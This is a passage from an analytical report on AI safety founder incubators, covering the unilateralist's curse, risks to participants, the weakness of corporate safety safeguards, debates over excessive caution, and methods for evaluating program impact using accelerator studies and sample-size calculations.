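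Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, and they compare several rules for this, such as holding a vote or letting an arbitrary person decide, such as the tallest. Choosing someone arbitrarily helps because the decision no longer defaults to the most optimistic person. The table applies rules like these to the five founders. Its last column covers a different idea, which is good but so unusual that each founder has only a 30% chance of seeing its value.

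| Rule | Harmful idea goes ahead | Good but unusual idea goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any founder may act | 41% | 83% |
| One chosen person decides | 10% | 30% |
| At least two founders must agree | 8% | 47% |
| A majority must agree | 1% | 16% |

In this example, requiring two people to agree looks like the best compromise. It stops most of the harmful projects and keeps more than half of the good ones that would otherwise have gone ahead. A co-founder can be the second person only if they judged the idea alone before hearing the pitch.

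Founders aren't independent, because they read the same essays and talk to the same advisers, so a vote won't catch a mistake they all share. A vote within an incubator's cohort is also likely to be too favorable, because the participants have all chosen to found something. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people never become able to carry out a project because they decided early on that it was a bad idea. The voters should include people who considered the idea and dropped it, and people who work in the area it would affect.

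A founder can also correct for the curse without consulting anyone, using a method from auctions. The winner of an auction has often paid too much because, as *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains, every other bidder thought the item was worth less. Sensible bidders therefore bid below their own estimate. Founders can similarly assume that they are the most optimistic of everyone who could have started the project, then ask whether it still looks good.

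In one version of the unilateralist's curse model, ideas are neutral on average and people's errors in judging them are as large as the real differences between ideas. If there is only one possible founder, they should act on any idea that looks better than neutral. If there are four, each should act only on an idea that looks at least one standard deviation better than neutral. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse affects people who take their own estimates at face value and shouldn't be treated as a law about everyone. In practice, a founder should find out why nobody has already pursued the idea. If nobody thought of it, or nobody had the skills, the founder has less reason to hesitate.

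### Harm to participants

Programs can also hurt founders. Founders often live on savings or credit while they wait for a grant decision. Ronak Mehta was spending $5,000 a month before burning out at Coordinal, and at that rate a four-month wait costs $20,000. An incubator can limit the debt by asking each founder at the start how much they can afford to lose, and asking again when they reach that amount. It should also avoid praising persistence so much that stopping feels like a betrayal.

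Participants are most vulnerable when one program houses them, pays them and vouches for them, as Catalyze originally planned to. Few people could afford two months in London without housing and pay, but a participant who falls out with the staff of such a program might lose a home, an income and a reference in the same week. Participants will therefore probably keep quiet about problems, especially in a field where their next employer is likely to know their last one.

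A housing allowance is safer than a room provided by the program, because the participant holds the lease. The program can also promise in writing to pay the stipend until a fixed date even if the participant leaves, and appoint someone outside the organization to hear complaints. It should not require anyone to sign away the right to criticize it. Anthropic put such clauses in some severance agreements, and backed away from them only after OpenAI was criticized in 2024 for a similar practice.

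### Whether safeguards hold

Besides selecting for values and helping with legal structures, Catalyze Impact planned to advise founders on whom to accept as investors or board members. Each of these measures is of some use, but the large AI companies have already tried most of them under severe commercial pressure.

Selecting founders for their values screens out people who don't care about safety, but it would probably have admitted the founders of Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warns of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". An interview about values is unlikely to detect this tendency in someone who has never been in a position to dominate. Asking candidates what would make them give up a lead over a less careful competitor might reveal more.

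Charters and boards have a poor record so far. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control when it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, but employees and investors could take most of the company's value elsewhere. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a trust that appoints some of its directors. Critics call this arrangement weak and open to investors' influence, though it has not yet had a public test like OpenAI's.

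A commenter on Catalyze's call suggested that the program keep an option to buy each organization for $1 billion, so that its founders would have little to gain from making it worth more. The program wouldn't need $1 billion itself, because it could sell the option to someone who had the money. However, the buyer might care even less about safety than the founders do. Most investors would also refuse to fund a company on those terms. OpenAI once had a milder limit, a cap on investors' returns, and removed it when it restructured in 2025.

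Company policies are easier to change than charters. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their AI and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. The institute is not a neutral observer, since its chair, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic. Military work may be defensible, but these companies gave up a public restriction when customers wanted something else.

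With staged funding, a donor pays for a few months at a time and can stop if the project starts to look dangerous. This works as long as the organization needs that donor's money. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public, and no philanthropist could have changed its plans by withholding a grant. Staging also favors ideas that show quick results. A funder can reduce this bias by tying payments to risk instead of output. For example, a team could get two years of salaries immediately but need approval before it releases a tool or trains a larger model.

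Outside review helps if the reviewers can block harmful work. After two studies that some people thought might help bioweapons developers, a group of scientific journals agreed in 2003 to screen papers for this danger and to seek outside advice. The agreement had no legal force, but anyone who wanted to publish in those journals had to go through the screening. The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies but has no such power over them. It gave Mistral, the leading European AI company, the lowest score, and Mistral replied that the method penalizes companies that let customers adapt and control their own models, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). An incubator has more leverage than the institute because it can require a review before introducing new organizations to funders.

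To limit capabilities externalities, Hobbhahn proposed consulting trusted outsiders to weigh the risks of publishing, then sharing the dangerous parts only with people who need them. This approach is vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, since one person with the same result can publish it. In the late 1970s, staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked out how the hydrogen bomb works, when only four governments are thought to have known and all four had kept it secret. Restricting publication is easy for a company because secrecy protects its products. But keeping a discovery from rivals doesn't improve safety if the company then uses it to build stronger AI or sells it to someone who will.

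Founders can also agree in advance on conditions for closing. Anthropic's commitments to pause were the best-known version, but the company dropped the unilateral ones in February 2026, when stopping alone would have meant falling behind its competitors. Small organizations without billions of dollars at stake do stop. The Existential Security Team moved away from incubation when its results didn't justify continuing, and Luthien ended within about 18 months of its founder joining Catalyze. Closing conditions are worth writing down early, with a named outsider to decide whether they have been met, because the founders will find it harder to agree later.

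Overall, no safeguard clearly held at a company once it conflicted with staying at the frontier. However, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with taking stands against its own interests, which suggests that some commitments survive some pressure. The record is also biased towards failure, since a company whose charter kept it small would have attracted little attention. Seldon may have had a success of this kind when it refused an investor who might have changed a young company's mission, although only Seldon's own account supports this. Incubators probably have their best chance to prevent harm at that early stage, when founders still need their help and have few offers to turn down.

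### Whether caution is overdone

An1lam thought the Longtermist Entrepreneurship team's fear of harm was real but exaggerated, and suspected that it served to justify an extreme form of the precautionary principle. In An1lam's view, funders should support projects with positive expected value, or at least make sure their whole portfolio does, even if some projects do damage. Refusing to fund useful work also does harm, though nobody gets blamed for it.

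*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* finds some historical support in an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that many advances came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. Under their rule, Galileo might have had to obey the Church, and Daniel Ellsberg might have had to keep the Pentagon Papers secret, since most others with access to them would presumably have voted against a leak. More Light, an organization in Catalyze's pilot, helps people act against this rule by protecting insiders who speak out about AI companies.

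Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures. Scholars may also have once been far too obedient, so the unilateralist's curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. They think this second explanation is weaker for modern science, which rewards originality, and it seems weaker still for an incubator, which selects people for their willingness to act. Ellsberg's case mainly shows that the people with access were the wrong group to vote on the decision, because the American public had a stake in it too.

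A commenter who had previously warned about accidental harm mostly agreed with An1lam. Unless a project would do great damage from the start, the commenter cared more about being able to shut it down than about preventing every mistake. Offering money and advice can even reduce the risk of harm, because founders who work closely with a funder are more likely to listen when the funder tells them to stop.

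The choice between these views depends on how likely and how large the worst harms are. Take an incubator that launches 20 organizations, each with these prospects:

- a 25% chance of a modest success, worth 4 units of benefit
- a 5% chance of a great success, worth 40
- otherwise, no effect.

If a program launches 20 organizations, each with a 25% chance of producing 4 units of benefit, a 5% chance of producing 40, and a 70% chance of having no effect, then each launch is worth 0.25 × 4 + 0.05 × 40 = 3 units on average, and the cohort is worth 60. If 1% of launches do 400 units of harm instead of having no effect, the average falls by 0.01 × 400 = 4 units to −1, and the cohort is worth −20. Launching 200 organizations instead of 20 would make the average result more predictable but wouldn't improve it, so the expected loss would be ten times as large.

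If each of the 20 organizations has an independent 1% chance of doing serious harm, the chance that none of them does is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. About four in five cohorts would therefore look like a success, and the incubator would be unlikely to notice the problem from its own experience.

Suppose a strict screen for dangerous projects halves the risk of harm but reduces the program's benefits by a fifth, because it rejects some good projects. Or suppose the program admits every applicant but closes three-quarters of the harmful projects before they do any damage.

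| Size of the harm | Value of the cohort with no safeguard | With a strict screen | With early closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | +40 | +38 | +55 |
| 200 units | +20 | +28 | +50 |
| 400 units | −20 | +8 | +40 |

The screen loses more than it saves if the harm is only 100 units, which is An1lam's complaint. If the harm is 400, the screen makes the program worth running when it otherwise wouldn't be. Early closure does better in every row, as the other commenter would expect, but this generously assumes that someone notices the harm in time and that the founders either agree to stop or run out of money. The AI companies described above had other funding long before their critics wanted them to stop.

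Kidd counts two possibly harmful companies against about 150 safety organizations, which suggests odds of roughly 1.3%. At that rate, and with the benefits assumed here, the program breaks even when one harmful company undoes the work of five or six great ones. People who think Anthropic or OpenAI brought a catastrophe much closer will estimate far more harm than that, while those who think the race was coming anyway will estimate far less. The rate for incubated organizations is probably lower than 1.3%, because few of them will be able to train frontier models.

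This is a reason to be strict with a few kinds of project and lenient with the rest. An incubator can safely let an inexperienced team try running a training course, since it can cancel the course next term. It should be much slower to approve a tool that anyone can copy once it is online, a campaign that might turn a government against AI safety as a whole, or a company whose plan requires it to build more powerful AI.

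## Measuring whether a program worked

Founder programs usually report how many organizations they launched and how much money those organizations raised. Both figures are easy to collect, but neither shows that the program made a difference. Stronger evidence comes from learning whether the organizations survive, whether anyone uses their work, and what would have happened without the program, but this is harder to find out.

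### What each measure proves

A launch shows that someone has chosen a project and started on it. Programs can count launches generously. Catalyze's eleven launches, for example, include TamperSec, which already had a full-time founder, and two projects that later merged. A funder who judges a program by its launches also gives the staff a reason to encourage founders to continue when they ought to stop.

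Money raised shows that the founders persuaded a funder, which means more if the funder is independent of the program. Catalyze Impact runs a donor network that mostly considers organizations from its own incubator, so the roughly $315,000 it reported for three of its organizations partly reflects how well it recruited donors. One very large success can also inflate a program's total, as Goodfire does in Halcyon's figures. And if donors would otherwise have given the money to another safety group, the field gains only if the new group does better work with it.

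Survival after two years shows that an organization still has funding, but a weak organization can survive by pleasing funders, and a sensible founder may close a failed attempt early. Survival is also easy to misjudge from outside. Hallen, Cohen and Bingham (2019) found in *Do Accelerators Work?* that some founders of failed startups didn't update their LinkedIn profiles until they had another job, so the researchers also looked for inactive social media accounts, expired web addresses and old copyright dates.

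Use of an organization's work by others is better evidence, because the user usually has no stake in the program. An AI company might run the organization's test, or a government might adopt its proposal. In 2023 Catalyze Impact aimed for its organizations to present about four papers at leading machine learning conferences within two years, which for the pilot means by early 2027. A conference paper shows that reviewers thought the work was sound, but not that anyone used it. This target would also miss a hardware company like TamperSec. Use can also be harmful, since a developer may use a safety test to build a more capable agent. An evaluator should ask users what they changed because of the work.

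Funders pay for the difference a program makes compared with what would have happened anyway, which nobody can observe directly. Even a good estimate of that difference can mislead if it concerns the wrong outcome. For example, Coordinal's founder couldn't imagine the company existing without Catalyze, but Coordinal was dormant about a year later.

### Organizations that several programs can claim

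In Catalyze Impact's published profiles, TamperSec credits four supporters: Catalyze, Entrepreneurs First's def/acc program, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Impact Academy, which runs fellowships. All four can fairly list TamperSec among their results, so a donor who adds up the four lists will count the company four times.

Luthien took part in Catalyze's pilot and was later listed on the program for Seldon Lab's second demo day. Its founder had also graduated from MATS. When Kidd gave Catalyze a grant, he disclosed that funders might judge MATS by its alumni's achievements, and that many of Catalyze's participants would probably be MATS alumni. All three programs could therefore have counted Luthien as a success, and none has much reason to publicize that Luthien closed.

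Careful estimates of counterfactual impact don't solve this problem, because the impacts of individual supporters may not add up to their combined impact. Suppose TamperSec would have failed if any one of its four supporters had been missing. Each could then truthfully claim full credit for the company, and the claims would add up to four companies. If any three of the four would have been enough, each supporter's counterfactual impact would be zero, even though TamperSec would have failed with no support from any of them.

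A funder comparing programs should ask each one to name the organizations it helped and every other program that helped them, then count each organization once. To divide the credit, the funder could ask founders to split 100 points among their supporters and "would have happened anyway". These answers would still be guesses, but the programs together could not receive more than full credit for any organization.

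### The eleven months Catalyze says it saved

Catalyze Impact's best-known result comes from asking its own participants. On Manifund, it reported that they thought the program had sped up their "founding journey" by about 11 months on average. In a later job advertisement, it wrote that the program had either made participants' organizations possible or sped up their progress by an average of 11 months. Only the later description mentions people who wouldn't have founded an organization without the program. They can't give a number of months saved, and it is unclear whether Catalyze left them out of the average.

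Catalyze doesn't appear to have published how many people answered its question about months saved, when it asked them, or how much their answers varied. A few high answers can raise an average well above what most people said. If eight people say three months and two say 43, the average is 11.

Several biases probably inflated the answers. The participants had spent weeks with the staff and still needed introductions to Catalyze's donors. They had just committed to a new organization and presumably wanted to believe their time had been well spent. Anyone who dropped out early may not have answered. Founders like to credit themselves, which would have lowered the answers, but probably by less while they still depended on the program.

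The question is also very hard to answer. The program lasted about three months, so saving 11 months implies that the same progress would otherwise have taken about 14. That is plausible for a researcher with no contacts or business experience, but less so for someone who arrived with a working project.

Catalyze could get a better answer by having an outsider ask participants before the program how long they expect to take alone, then ask again, anonymously, a year after it ends. It could also find out how long similar applicants took after Catalyze rejected them.

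### Causal studies of startup accelerators

No AI safety incubator appears to have published a comparison between its participants and similar applicants it turned away. Economists have made such comparisons for ordinary startups.

Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017), in *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, studied Start-Up Chile, a government program that gives startups about $40,000 and six months of office space without taking shares. Outside judges rank the applicants, and the program usually takes the top 100 in each round. A startup ranked 99th is probably much like one ranked 102nd, so a sudden difference in results at the cutoff likely comes from the program. Comparing applicants just above and below a cutoff in this way is called a regression discontinuity design. The data covered seven rounds with 3,258 applicants, 616 of whom took part.

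The researchers found no evidence that the money and office space alone affected fundraising, size or survival, but they could have missed a modest effect. Some startups above the cutoff declined their places and some below it got in, so being above the cutoff raised the chance of taking part by only about 17 percentage points.

Participants could also compete for a place in an "entrepreneurship school". Those who got in had monthly 30-minute meetings with staff, other founders and industry experts, where they set goals and had to account for their progress. They also met prominent visitors and got publicity. Staff generally rejected anyone whose pitch scored below 3.6, which created a second cutoff. The researchers had scores for 276 competitors, 59 of whom attended the school.

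The school had a large effect when combined with the money and office space. Average capital raised tripled from $37,000 to $112,000, and the average number of employees doubled from 0.9 to 1.8. It is unclear how much of this came from the meetings and how much from the prestige of being chosen. Leatherbee was on Start-Up Chile's advisory board at the time.

Hallen and colleagues obtained confidential records from three well-regarded American accelerators, covering four cohorts from 2011 and 2012. From more than 3,100 applicants, they compared 45 startups that were admitted with 217 that reached the second-to-last round but weren't admitted. The accelerators' directors considered the two groups almost indistinguishable. The researchers adjusted for remaining differences, such as the founders' experience and earlier web traffic, and collected results in 2014.

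| Cohort | Still operating or acquired | At least 11 employees | Money raised | Web traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator B, 2012 | +26.1 points | +75.4 points | +171% | +917% |
| Accelerator E, 2012 | +31.5 points | +30.5 points | +47% | +705% |
| Accelerator X, 2012 | +34.5 points | No clear effect | +47% | +88% |
| Accelerator E, 2011 | +20.8 points | No clear effect | No clear effect | −33% |

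Accelerator E's results differed greatly between two consecutive years, and its directors thought the program had improved. Hallen and colleagues also tested whether startups gained mainly from the accelerator's reputation, in which case unknown teams should have benefited most. Teams with an experienced founder gained more funding instead, which suggests that the advice mattered.

In *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?*, Yu compared about 900 companies from 13 accelerators with 900 similar companies. The accelerator companies closed earlier and more often, and those that closed had raised less money before closing. Yu thinks this is because accelerators help founders judge sooner whether their company will work, so they waste less on one that won't.

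The newest large study, *Beyond Demo Day* (Baek and Hegde, 2026), helps reconcile these results. It uses data on about 750,000 American startups and 329 accelerators to estimate how much each program added, allowing for the fact that better startups join better programs. Most programs left startups worse off than if they had joined no accelerator, while a few produced large gains. NYU Stern's *Most Startup Accelerators Destroy Value* puts the share doing harm at 60–80%. The best programs improved long-term results and sped up the closure of weaker companies. Hegde founded one of the programs that did well, Endless Frontier Labs, but this doesn't explain why so many others did badly.

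A study of 8,580 startups in 408 accelerators found better results on average. According to the Strategic Management Society, startups that completed a program raised more money, earned more and created more jobs. Counting only startups that finished may overstate the programs' benefits, because struggling teams are more likely to drop out. Both large studies found that results depend heavily on the program, so Y Combinator's results don't justify a new incubator.

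### What applies to small nonprofit cohorts

Start-Up Chile is the closest match to an AI safety incubator, because it took young companies and didn't need to make a profit from them. But its average applicant already had two or three employees, and about half had a prototype or were working on one. Many of Catalyze's participants had neither employees nor a prototype.

The most useful lesson is probably that regular meetings where founders have to explain their progress are worth the staff time. They cost little, and a program doesn't have to be famous to hold them. The evidence that money and office space do little by themselves is weaker, and it may not apply to safety nonprofits. A Chilean applicant who didn't get the grant could look for customers or investors, but a safety researcher without a stipend may have to take another job.

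Yu's result is a reason not to count every nonprofit closure as a failure. But nonprofits have no customers to show them that an idea is bad, so the program has to find out through critical reviewers or a difficult early test.

The effect sizes are the results least transferable to AI safety programs, because the studies measured money, staff, web traffic and survival, and a safety nonprofit can improve on all of these without making AI any safer.

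### Cost per organization

The table below leaves out seed funding. A dash means no figure appears to be public. For Catalyze, the lower costs are based on the $130,000 it had raised by mid-2024, and the higher ones are based on its original budget of $635,000.

| Program | Cost | Staff time | Launched | Cost per launch | Still active | Cost per active organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
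| Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project | About $300,000 | 2 person-years | 0 | None launched | 0 | None active |
| Existential Security Team | – | 2.5 staff-years | 1 | – | 1, if the pilot became Vista | – |
| Catalyze's pilot | $130,000–635,000 | 2.7 staff-years planned | 11 | $12,000–58,000 | At most 8 | At least $16,000–79,000 |
| AIM's charity program | $20,000–50,000 in stipends per charity; staff cost – | 500–850 research hours per recommended idea | More than 50 | More than $20,000–50,000 | About 75% after two years | More than $27,000–67,000 |
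| AIM's Founding to Give | About £520,000 in direct costs | – | 24 | £22,000 | – | – |
| Halcyon Futures | Up to $2.1 million a year | About 3 people | About 8 a year | Up to $260,000 | – | – |

The cheapest programs in this table aren't necessarily the most efficient. Catalyze's cost per launch is low partly because several founders brought projects with them, and the figures for AIM's charities leave out staff pay. At an assumed $100,000 per staff-year, the Existential Security Team spent $250,000 on its one launch, but that included doing the research and finding the founders.

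The cost per active organization depends heavily on how many are still active. Catalyze's upper limit of eight counts every organization whose status is unclear as active. TamperSec is the only one of the eight known to have won a large grant in 2026. If it were the only one still active, the cost per active organization would be the cost of the whole pilot, and other programs would have paid for part of the result.

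### An evaluation a funder could run

Measurement has to start before the program does, because the comparison group is easy to lose. Many of the accelerators that Hallen and colleagues approached had no systematic records, and staff had to search old emails for their lists of finalists. An AI safety program could save the names and scores of everyone who reached the last round, with their permission to contact them later. The two-week co-founding program now starting in San Francisco already has a suitable comparison group, because its organizer, keesbrinkmans, rejected some excellent applicants for lack of space.

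The people a program picks will still differ somewhat from those it narrowly rejects, but a lottery among borderline applicants removes most of these differences. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (2018) examines a method in which the strongest candidates get a place, the weakest don't, and chance decides for those in between. A program with 20 places could admit its ten clear favorites and draw lots among the next 20 applicants for the other ten places. This should barely lower the quality of the cohort, since selectors are bad at ranking people who are that close together.

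The evaluation should follow people instead of organizations. A rejected applicant may join an existing team and do more good there than by founding something, and a comparison of new organizations would miss this. The evaluation should also include people who leave the field. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compared scientists who narrowly missed a grant with those who narrowly won one. Among those who stayed active, the near misses later had more highly cited papers. Rejection may have made them work harder, or driven out the less determined. Either effect would distort a comparison that left out people who quit.

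Before applications open, the funder and the program should agree on one main outcome and write down how they will treat mergers, closures and changes of direction. Catalyze did well to publish targets in advance, although some measured satisfaction more than results. For example, it wanted more than 80% of graduates to recommend the program, and participants to make an average of at least 20 new contacts they could ask for a favor.

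A good main outcome would be the quality of each person's best work after three years, as judged by outside experts. The experts would see the work of participants and rejected applicants mixed together, with names, logos and acknowledgments removed. They will still recognize some of it because the field is small, and they should say when they do. Policy campaigns are hard to disguise, so the experts could instead rate a short neutral summary of what each campaign changed.

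Rejected applicants have little reason to answer surveys. Only 9% of Start-Up Chile's applicants answered the researchers' survey, while 72% of participants answered the accelerator's own. The funder should therefore pay people for replying, and check public records for those who don't. It should also ask rejected applicants which other programs they joined, since 15% of the startups that Hallen and colleagues used for comparison later entered another accelerator.

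Following 40 people for three years at $200 a year each would cost $24,000. If three experts each spent two hours on every person's work at $150 an hour, that would add $36,000. The total of $60,000 is less than a tenth of Catalyze's original budget.

A single cohort is too small to show much, even with a good method. Suppose an evaluation compares 11 participants with 11 rejected applicants, and after three years three of the rejected applicants are doing valuable safety work. If eight of the participants are too, luck alone would produce a difference at least that large about 9% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%, which would take nine participants.

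The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²,

where *p* and *q* are the true success rates with and without the program. The 7.85 gives the evaluation an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% standard. If 30% of people would succeed without the program, the formula gives these results:

| Success rate with the program | People needed in each group | Cohorts of eleven |
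|---|---|---|
| 40% | About 350 | 32 |
| 50% | About 90 | 8 |
| 60% | About 40 | 4 |
| 70% | About 21 | 2 |
| 80% | About 12 | 1 |

An increase in the success rate from 30% to 50% would be very valuable, but an evaluation of one cohort would probably miss it. Expert ratings contain more information than a yes-or-no outcome, but with 11 people in each group, the average ratings would still have to differ by about 1.2 standard deviations for the evaluation to detect a difference. Start-Up Chile's school had effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, which would take about 175 people in each group to detect.

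Programs therefore need to pool their results. A large funder such as Coefficient Giving could require every incubator it supports to keep the same records and measure the same main outcome. Eight cohorts of eleven would then be enough to detect an increase from 30% to 50%, although the result would be an average across programs and would not show which one was best.
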